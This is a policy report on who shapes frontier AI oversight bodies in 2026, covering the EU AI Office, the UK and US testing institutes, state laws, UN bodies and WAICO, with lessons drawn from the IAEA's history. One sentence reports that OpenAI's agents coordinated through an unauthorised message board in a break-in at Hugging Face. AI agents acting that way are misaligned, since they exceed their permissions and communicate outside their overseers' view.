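The EU's AI Office is one of the young public authorities that matter most to frontier labs. It has to supervise the makers of general-purpose models with the help of the Code of Practice until Europe has a standard for those models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. State officials in California and New York apply their states' new laws on the most capable models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

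### How large and how powerful these bodies are

The British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). The article counts $15 million a year for CAISI, including part of a loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the $10 million that Congress provides, which it puts at about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

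| Body | Age in December 2026 | Staff | Yearly budget | Power over labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Nearly 3 years | More than 125 in 2025 | About €46 million to start with | Can demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| UK AI Security Institute | 3 years | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | $80–90 million | None |
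| CAISI | 3 years | Less than a third of the UK institute's | $10–15 million | None |
| State authorities | California's law is 11 months old; New York's starts on 1 January 2027 | Existing officials in California, a new office in New York | Part of larger departments' budgets | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million and then $3 million in New York |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report serious incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, and to protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can sue developers that don't comply. The RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. New York is assigning oversight to its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

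A lab could easily afford the state fines. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, an AI Office fine of three per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, so the AI Office is the only one of these bodies that could fine a large lab enough to affect its plans. The British institute knows a great deal about frontier models but depends on labs to give it access and to act on what it finds.

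### What changed in the safety institutes' work

Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes in November 2023. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute formed a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI, for example to commit fraud or make images of child abuse.

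Most of the British institute's technical work continued, including research on how people might lose control of AI. Its testers still find problems that labs take seriously enough to publish. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. A Conservative government founded the institute and a Labour one kept it, which suggests it has some protection from politics even without a law establishing it.

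The American institute changed more. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions for the institute's research partners had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a mandate that IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank) describes as more focused on national security and foreign AI. CAISI then published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

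But it kept testing American models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, and announced that it had renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) observed that the center had continued evaluating models even though people had expected it to turn from safety to accelerating AI. So up to that point, the new name had changed the center's emphasis more than its work.

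The more damaging changes came in 2026, and most of them had nothing to do with the name:

- In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months.
- In June President Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency the job of developing a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.
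- In the same month the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.
- By November officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center also had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI.

CAISI had little say even when its own department, Commerce, restricted foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable in June. It had apparently tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer reports that its findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

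#### Openness to influence or exposure to the government?

Ministers or White House officials made almost all of these changes. Other people who tried to change CAISI in 2026 had much less success. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it publish as much of its research as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. The center still wasn't publishing in November. If a senator from the president's own party can't get a research report released, an ordinary staff member has little chance of changing what the center is for.

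Staff can still influence the technical work. If someone at CAISI designs a good test for biological weapons risk, the NSA or the British institute may use it for years. But the public may not see the results, and the government may not act on them.

Some people hope closer ties to the White House will bring the center more prominence and money. ABC News also reports a worry that officials might alter or bury findings to please the industry. Both could happen, because an office close to the president can have a lot of influence while he agrees with it.

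The obvious protection is to write CAISI into law, which has support from both parties. In June, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would do so and give the centre $20 million a year. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also calls on Congress to authorise the centre, to protect its current mission "against political turnover".

A law would entrench whatever mission CAISI had when the law passed. In 2024 that would have been safety, and now it would probably be national security and competition with China. People who want to influence the center should therefore care as much about the bill's wording as about the center's budget. They might start by seeking a duty to publish, which would be useful under any mission.

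### How outsiders helped write Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but leaves most of the detail on how to do so to a voluntary code. Because the AI Office published the drafts, outsiders' changes to the code are easier to trace than their changes to any other frontier AI rule.

Drafting began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. Thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, led four working groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk. Participants sent written comments on each draft and discussed it in meetings, and the chairs then revised it.

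| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | An outline, whose list of serious risks included large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | More detailed measures, with indicators for judging whether companies met them |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Shorter, without most of the indicators; discrimination became a risk that companies could choose to consider |
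| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Companies had to look for other serious risks too, including risks to fundamental rights |

From the third draft onwards, the code required companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Campaigners and several members of the European Parliament objected that this made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional. The final version partly reversed the change, but by less than the objectors wanted, because each company still decides which additional risks its model poses.

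The final code also requires companies to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. It makes exceptions for a model that is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, and for a company that looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. This requirement came more than a year before Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators, though it doesn't oblige companies to give evaluators the same access as employees.

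Some participants had more influence than others. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that the AI Office had invited the model makers to separate workshops with the chairs. Most other participants had to submit questions online during large meetings and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

The Commission published a first list of 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese labs was on the list.

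This window met the test for being open, but it is harder to say how much influence it allowed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had safety frameworks, and much of the code's safety chapter calls for what those frameworks contained. But a lab can't rewrite the code by itself. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause alone, but as a signatory it must still hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, though it writes the criteria itself. It could withdraw its signature, but would then have to show the AI Office that it complies with the Act some other way.

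An academic who held no position in a company or government could influence this rule through ten months of part-time work. Most people have much less influence for the same effort at a lab or on a standards committee. But the opportunity came only once, and the AI Office chose who would write the rule.

### What is still undecided in December 2026

In Europe, the main uncertainty is enforcement. The AI Office has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office has to decide how much evidence to demand, when to test a model itself and whether to be more patient with companies that signed the code. Its first few cases will probably set expectations that later officials find awkward to change. People who join the office now, or advise it on those cases, may therefore have more influence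 than those who arrive in 2029.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. Congress has argued mostly about preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years and put little in their place.

The most developed federal proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft they released in June. Seven weeks later they introduced a revised part of it as the FRONTIER Act. Representative Trahan's office says that, after criticism from the consumer group Public Knowledge, they narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill itself addresses. States would keep powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.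 Public Knowledge now supports the bill.

Nat Purser of AVERI, an auditing research group, had also objected to the draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, she praised the revised bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions, and said they should give people confidence that Congress is "worth engaging". Some of the credit given to outside critics for the changes comes from the sponsors and their allies, who have reason to be generous. Outsiders also tend to succeed when a sponsor already needs what they are asking for, and these sponsors needed votes. Transformer reports that the broad preemption had put off most Democrats and left the draft with little chance of passing.

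The bill is still far from becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. Unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill to put CAISI into law has the same deadline.

Democrats will control both chambers from that day, which will give them the power to demand documents and testimony. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) are keeping a list of the inquiries into AI companies and chip policy that members have promised, in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. AI safety has also become an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates asking for independent evaluation, a select committee on AI, and consideration of a ban on AI systems that improve themselves (Senator Hickenlooper's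 office, 2026). One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

New committees need staff, and very few people in Congress understand frontier AI, so these jobs may be among the best openings anywhere for technically trained newcomers. Passing a law would be difficult. Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to have at most 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance, and Trump could veto any bill they passed.

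The administration prefers voluntary arrangements. It finished a framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework had not been published. Outsiders can hardly suggest improvements to it until they can read it. The NSA has a key role in the testing, and its deputy director would not say which companies take part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

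### Which companies should a law cover, and what should it require?

Most existing rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 53 kept that figure and added duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that computing power is a poor guide to danger and is becoming a worse one. Soon after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending longer on each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's computing threshold.

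The amount of computing used to train a model is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing that a lab uses to generate training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. They also ask whether the law should cover a model built with a much more efficient design that a covered model discovered. Two states could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the limit.

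One proposal would regulate AI companies rather than individual models. The law would apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, which would currently cover five to ten firms in the United States. It could address dangers that don't belong to any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or the theft of a secret training method. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change faster than legislators can list them.

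This seems the better approach for frontier labs, especially now that they use powerful models internally for months before selling them. But it can miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, and regulators would need rules to stop a large company from dividing its spending among subsidiaries. A spending threshold might catch most of these cases if the rules also covered models that do badly in government tests, though someone would have to test the small company's model first.

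The FRONTIER Act goes some way in this direction. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation still calls for "critical changes" in the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

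Dario Amodei's November essay addresses what a law should require, not whom it should cover, so legislators could combine his proposals with Ball and Ramakrishnan's. Amodei lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The FRONTIER Act already covers much of the first two. The last two would limit how fast a company may develop AI, which no American law now does.

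Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states could go further in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would accept federal preemption on subjects such as deepfakes, but not on frontier safety.

That is almost the reverse of the FRONTIER Act, which would leave child safety to the states and make catastrophic risk a federal responsibility. Since SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly about catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act could override much of both. Congress might then quickly undo the work of state officials who had spent two years figuring out how to enforce the RAISE Act, though they would still have experience that a new federal regulator would badly need.

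### Have the labs captured the bodies that oversee them?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule may be worth billions to a few companies and only a little to each member of the public, so the companies put far more effort into influencing it. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who get their information, colleagues and next jobs from an industry can come to see problems as it does.

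AI has most of the conditions for this. British and American testing depends on agreements with the labs, so the labs decide what government testers see. The labs' safety frameworks served as models for the Code of Practice and SB 53, and Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 before it passed. Staff move in both directions between the labs and government. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister on AI, used to work at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a former research leader at OpenAI, was CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September.

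CAISI may start to receive industry money. IFP, a think tank, supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and partnerships at CAISI and its parent agency. IFP says Congress should still fund the core work, but a tester whose fellowship depends on OpenAI's money might hesitate to report that an OpenAI model is unsafe.

None of this proves capture, because a well-informed body would look much the same. What the labs opposed, and whether they got their way, is more revealing. The clearest example is New York, where the legislature passed a RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies lobbied against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut both maximum fines by 90% and brought the text closer to California's law.

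The other evidence is mixed. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, which suggests the code contains something a large company disliked. The British institute's testers keep finding flaws that the labs then have to fix. Amodei's speed limits would restrict Anthropic along with its rivals, but they might also help a leading company keep its lead.

The White House threatens CAISI's independence more immediately than the labs do. It removed a director partly because he used to work at Anthropic, the opposite of what we would expect if Anthropic had captured the agency, though other companies may still benefit. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI. Business leaders who can call the president don't need to win over a testing office with a budget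 of $10 million a year.

Defenders of close ties between labs and regulators reply that regulators can't oversee labs without such ties. Labs keep much of what they know secret from competitors, so officials can't learn it from published research. IFP points out that weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to it. Regulators who had never worked with such a model would write worse rules and might easily miss a danger that any lab employee could have pointed out.

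That reply is right that governments need knowledge, but they can get it without relying entirely on what the labs tell them if they have enough experts of their own to repeat a test and notice what a company has left out. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. At a hearing covered in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte put the figure closer to $100 million, which Anthropic takes in about every 13 hours.

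Publishing results also helps protect an agency from capture, because independent researchers can then check whether it has been too lenient with a lab. When the White House stopped CAISI's reports, it removed one of the easier protections against capture by labs, the White House itself or anyone else.

Pay will remain a problem even with a larger budget. IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000 for a CAISI scientist, a small fraction of what OpenAI spends on its average employee in Britain. At the same hearing Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested recruiting experts for "tours of duty". Short postings would bring in recent knowledge, but an official who expects to return to a lab in two years has a reason not to annoy it. Governments could require her to sell her shares and wait a year before going back, if they paid her enough to accept.

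## Who is shaping the international AI institutions now being founded?

National regulators have little power over labs in other countries, although those labs' models can do harm anywhere. Governments have therefore also been building four international bodies. Two belong to the United Nations, one is a network of government testing institutes, and China leads the fourth.

### What each body can do so far

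| Body | Its job | Members | Already settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Annual reports and shorter briefs on the evidence | 40 experts | Size, three-year terms, civilian uses of AI only, no policy recommendations | Which subjects it covers and how it gets evidence from labs |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Regular meetings of governments, with companies and others attending | All UN members | No binding decisions | What governments do with the discussions |
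| International network of AI safety institutes | Joint tests and shared methods | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Technical work only | Whether its methods become common standards |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Cooperation on AI, including wider access to it | At least 37 signatories by the end of July 2026 | Shanghai headquarters, a Council and a Secretariat | Whether it writes binding rules, and how it works with the UN |

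The General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but may not recommend policies, a restriction that was probably needed to get so many governments to agree.

Even so, the panel has already embarrassed a lab. As the General Assembly opened in September, the panel published an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Whoever proposed that subject probably influenced what ambassadors discussed that month.

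The dialogue is more of a discussion forum, where the chairs summarise what was said and no government has to sign anything. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes its first meeting, in New York on 25 September 2025, and the General Assembly scheduled full sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. But both UN bodies grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement that the General Assembly is due to review in its 2027–28 session. Reformers could use that review to ask for more, such as a right for the panel to request information from labs.

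The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates the network, and China is not a member. The network has no treaty behind it, so it can only be as strong as its members' domestic institutes, which ministers can redirect.

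WAICO is the most formal of the four. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) records.

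The Council will make WAICO's decisions and can admit observers, while the Secretariat will carry them out (SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) thinks WAICO could adopt binding principles without another treaty. He also argues that the UN could hardly ignore such rules if it ever asked its own panel to draft a legal instrument. This is speculative, but it suggests that the Council's first few decisions could matter well beyond WAICO's members. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

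Budget figures are scarce for all four. The UN is short of money, and the UN bodies rely largely on existing UN staff and voluntary contributions. The institutes in the network mostly pay for their own work. China will presumably pay much of WAICO's early costs, which would give it more influence than its vote alone would.

### What the Security Council heard on 23 September 2026

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and called a high-level meeting on AI. In *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, spoke alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

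Bengio told the ambassadors that the labs were racing by choice: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). Their requests overlapped considerably. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) has the fullest list, and Stanciuc adds Bengio's call for licences.

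Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, told the same meeting that his country would make AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave more detail on 30 November. He wants a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

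| Request to the Council | Who made it | In Britain's four guardrails? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI incidents | All four speakers | Yes |
| Common standards for testing models | Altman, Amodei | Not directly, but Britain's AI Security Institute will publish standards for discussion |
| Ways for states to assess models and verify promises | Amodei | Partly, through independent experts |
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | Only in general terms |
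| Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Bengio | Partly, in the guardrail on control |
| Secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities | Altman | No |
| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio | No |
| Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did | Delangue | No |

The United States rejected most of this in advance. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Kratsios wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global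 safety rules*). This approach would suit the network of institutes fairly well but leave the UN with little to do.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation but warned against cliques that force countries to take sides. Russia's representative said each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus (Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). China and Russia can each veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council is very unlikely to create a body with real powers soon.

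Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the US Treasury secretary said the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents affecting national security (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). By October, the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents. Amodei had asked the UN Security Council for something similar, but the two governments most able to provide it preferred to negotiate in private.

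### How much are the labs shaping the bodies that might constrain them?

Lab heads have had unusual access to these discussions. Altman addressed the Security Council on 23 September and dined at the White House with Trump and Xi the next evening. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he announced his four guardrails, and planned to speak to Altman too. A little-known safety researcher would be unlikely to get a meeting even with one of Burnham's officials.

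The labs' requests, such as incident reports and common tests, would also cost them little revenue, whereas a licensing regulator could stop a lab from releasing a model. Neither Altman nor Amodei is recorded as asking the Council for licences, although Altman proposed a licensing agency for the most capable AI when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Delangue's request for more use of open-source tools also suits his business, since Hugging Face hosts open models.

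But Altman also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, which is close to the reasoning behind a licence. Amodei's verification system could eventually let governments enforce a slowdown. Bengio, who has told staff to leave the labs, also asked for incident reporting, so its inclusion in the Manchester Compact isn't evidence of capture.

It is more informative to track the proposals that Bengio made to the Council and the lab heads did not. Britain's plan omits one of these, licences, but it gives each guardrail only a sentence, and British officials may have left licences out because Washington would refuse them. If licences or something like them appear in a later draft and are dropped after talks with the companies, that would be much better evidence of the companies' influence.

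Britain's plan is probably the easiest of these texts to influence now. In a written answer to Parliament on 27 November, the Foreign Office said it would share its full G20 priorities only after the Miami summit in mid-December. The AI Security Institute is due to publish its proposed standards before then. Its staff, and outsiders they already trust, may have more say over the first draft than most governments will.

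The plan could still fail. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so failure at the G20 would leave it with no agreement and a late start on a law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of both the US and China.

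### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments faced a similar problem after the Second World War. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy. That spring a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They argued that inspectors alone could not keep up with governments determined to cheat, so an international authority should own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Inspectors would then not have to work out what a national plant was for, because its existence would be a violation.

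President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working. The Soviet Union had no bomb yet, wanted the American ones destroyed first, and would not give up its veto. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

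Baruch's additions made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept, but a milder version would probably have failed too, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had about as much influence over a founding text as any expert could hope for, but it made almost no difference because the Soviet government, one of the two that mattered, did not want what they had written.

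### How governments settled the IAEA's statute

President Eisenhower revived the idea in a more modest form in December 1953. He proposed an agency that would hold nuclear material contributed by the major powers and help other countries use it peacefully. A group of mostly Western governments drafted a statute for what became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the Soviet Union, India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia joined the talks in 1956. Eighty-one countries adopted the statute that October, and it came into force in July 1957.

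By then both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and the statute did not require either to give them up. Both could see some advantage in an agency that discouraged other countries from building their own.

Weaker countries still changed the text within those limits. Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, objected that only countries that needed help would be inspected. The final conference reduced the agency's control over plutonium, letting countries keep what they needed for peaceful work under continued inspection. Bhabha also helped devise the formula for seats on the agency's board, which reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and within each region.

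| Choice made in 1956 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The agency both promotes nuclear energy and guards against its military use | Still in force |
| The board favours technically advanced countries | The formula survives, though the board grew from 23 members to 35 |
| The agency reports violations to the Security Council | Still in force; it later reported Iraq, North Korea and Iran |
| The agency stores and supplies nuclear material | Little used, because suppliers sold directly to customers; the agency opened a small reserve in Kazakhstan in 2017 |
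| Inspectors have broad rights of access | Governments narrowed these in practice in the early 1970s and widened them in the 1990s |

The board's composition shows how hard it can be to change what a founding text sets. An amendment needs two thirds of the votes at the agency's general conference, then ratification by two thirds of all members. In 1999, members approved an amendment to enlarge the board again, but more than 25 years later too few had ratified it.

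### What changed after inspectors found Iraq's programme

The statute promised inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" in the projects it covered, but the agency needed a separate agreement with each country before it could inspect anything. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, governments negotiated a model agreement for these inspections. West Germany and Japan, among others, worried about costs and industrial secrets. Under the resulting terms, inspectors normally checked only the material that a country had declared, at agreed points in each plant. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence raise a similar problem, because protecting the inspected party's secrets limits what the inspector can use.

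Iraq had accepted these terms. Inspectors visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha regularly and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the agency far wider powers in Iraq, and its inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at Tuwaitha.

The agency then strengthened its ordinary inspections in stages. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency already had the right to demand special inspections of undeclared sites. Inspectors began to swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which can reveal undeclared work. In 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which a country gives the agency much more information and lets inspectors into more places at short notice. About 140 countries have since brought one into force.

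None of this required amending the statute, because the founders had given the agency general powers that later officials could build on once a crisis had made governments willing. If the founders had written the routines of 1957 into the statute as carefully as the rules for board seats, governments might still not have ratified the reforms.

But the new powers worked only where governments cooperated. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea, which refused and announced it would leave the treaty. The Security Council only urged it to comply. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2006.

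### Is the founding text the best place to push?

People who favour working on founding texts can point to the IAEA, where a few words from 1956 still determine who sits on the board. India won changes then that would have been very hard to win later. A similar opportunity exists at WAICO, whose Council has not yet decided how it will work, and at the UN panel, whose members are choosing their subjects and methods.

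The nuclear history mostly supports the objection that great powers decide what any such text can contain. The ambitious plan failed when they disagreed, and the weaker one succeeded when neither had to give up much. But Bhabha's success shows that other people can shape much of the text once the powers want some agreement, and the 1990s show that what the powers will accept can change. The value of drafting therefore depends heavily on whether an agreement is near. One does not seem near on licensing or a global regulator, but the US–China deal suggests one might be on incident reporting.

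People drafting rules for these bodies now should therefore probably spend less effort on the strongest possible rule and more on general powers that others can use later. For the UN panel, that could mean a right to request evidence from any developer, even if most developers refuse at first. For the Manchester Compact, it could mean a clause that lets independent experts decide which tests to run and sets a fixed date for reviewing the list. It would be unwise to give any of these bodies membership or voting rules that can be amended only if two thirds of the world's countries agree.

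The IAEA is a poor model for AI in one respect. The superpowers could support it because it mainly inspected other countries, and those inspections were still useful because each new nuclear power added to the danger. The most capable AI models come from companies in the United States, with Chinese labs some months behind. An agency that exempted both countries would be the easiest to negotiate, but it would have no access to the labs that most need inspecting. To give inspectors access to those labs, Washington and Beijing would have to accept checks on their own companies. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of some of their own missiles only in 1987, and they did so through a bilateral treaty rather than an international agency.

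## Does influence over a young body count for more than influence over a lab?

Homi Bhabha could shape the IAEA's founding text because India sent him to negotiate it. Someone with ten years to give to AI institutions has to choose where to work, so they need a way to compare the value of shaping a clause in a standard with that of shaping a lab's testing policy.

She can turn MacAskill's three criteria into a rough calculation. For a norm that restrains AI developers, her leverage is:

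chance that her effort changes the norm × share of frontier development it governs × compliance × expected years in force

The first factor accounts for contingency, so it should exclude cases in which somebody else would have won the same norm. Share and compliance are proxies for significance, and years in force is a proxy for persistence. The formula assumes that she would seek the same norm in both places. If one norm is about keeping records and the other is about pausing training, she also has to judge how much good each does per year.

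### How the time available changes the answer

Suppose a norm takes d years to bind anyone, and norms of its kind disappear at a yearly rate h, because a lab drops them or a government abolishes the body behind them. Suppose also that the decisive period ends T years from now, when people will have made the choices about AI that matter most. The chance that the norm survives for t years is e^(−ht). Adding up those chances from d to T gives:

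expected years in force = (e^(−hd) − e^(−hT))/h

The inputs below are invented for illustration. The lab norm takes effect at once and lasts two years on average. The standard takes two and a half years to bind anyone but lasts five times as long on average.

| Norm | Expected years in force if T = 3 | Expected years in force if T = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab norm (d = 0, h = 0.5) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Standard (d = 2.5, h = 0.1) | 0.4 | 5.6 |

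The lab norm does better than the standard over three years but worse over fifteen, and the two are equal at about 5.2 years. So two people who agree about everything that happens inside labs and committees can still give opposite career advice if one expects the decisive choices by 2029 and the other by 2041.

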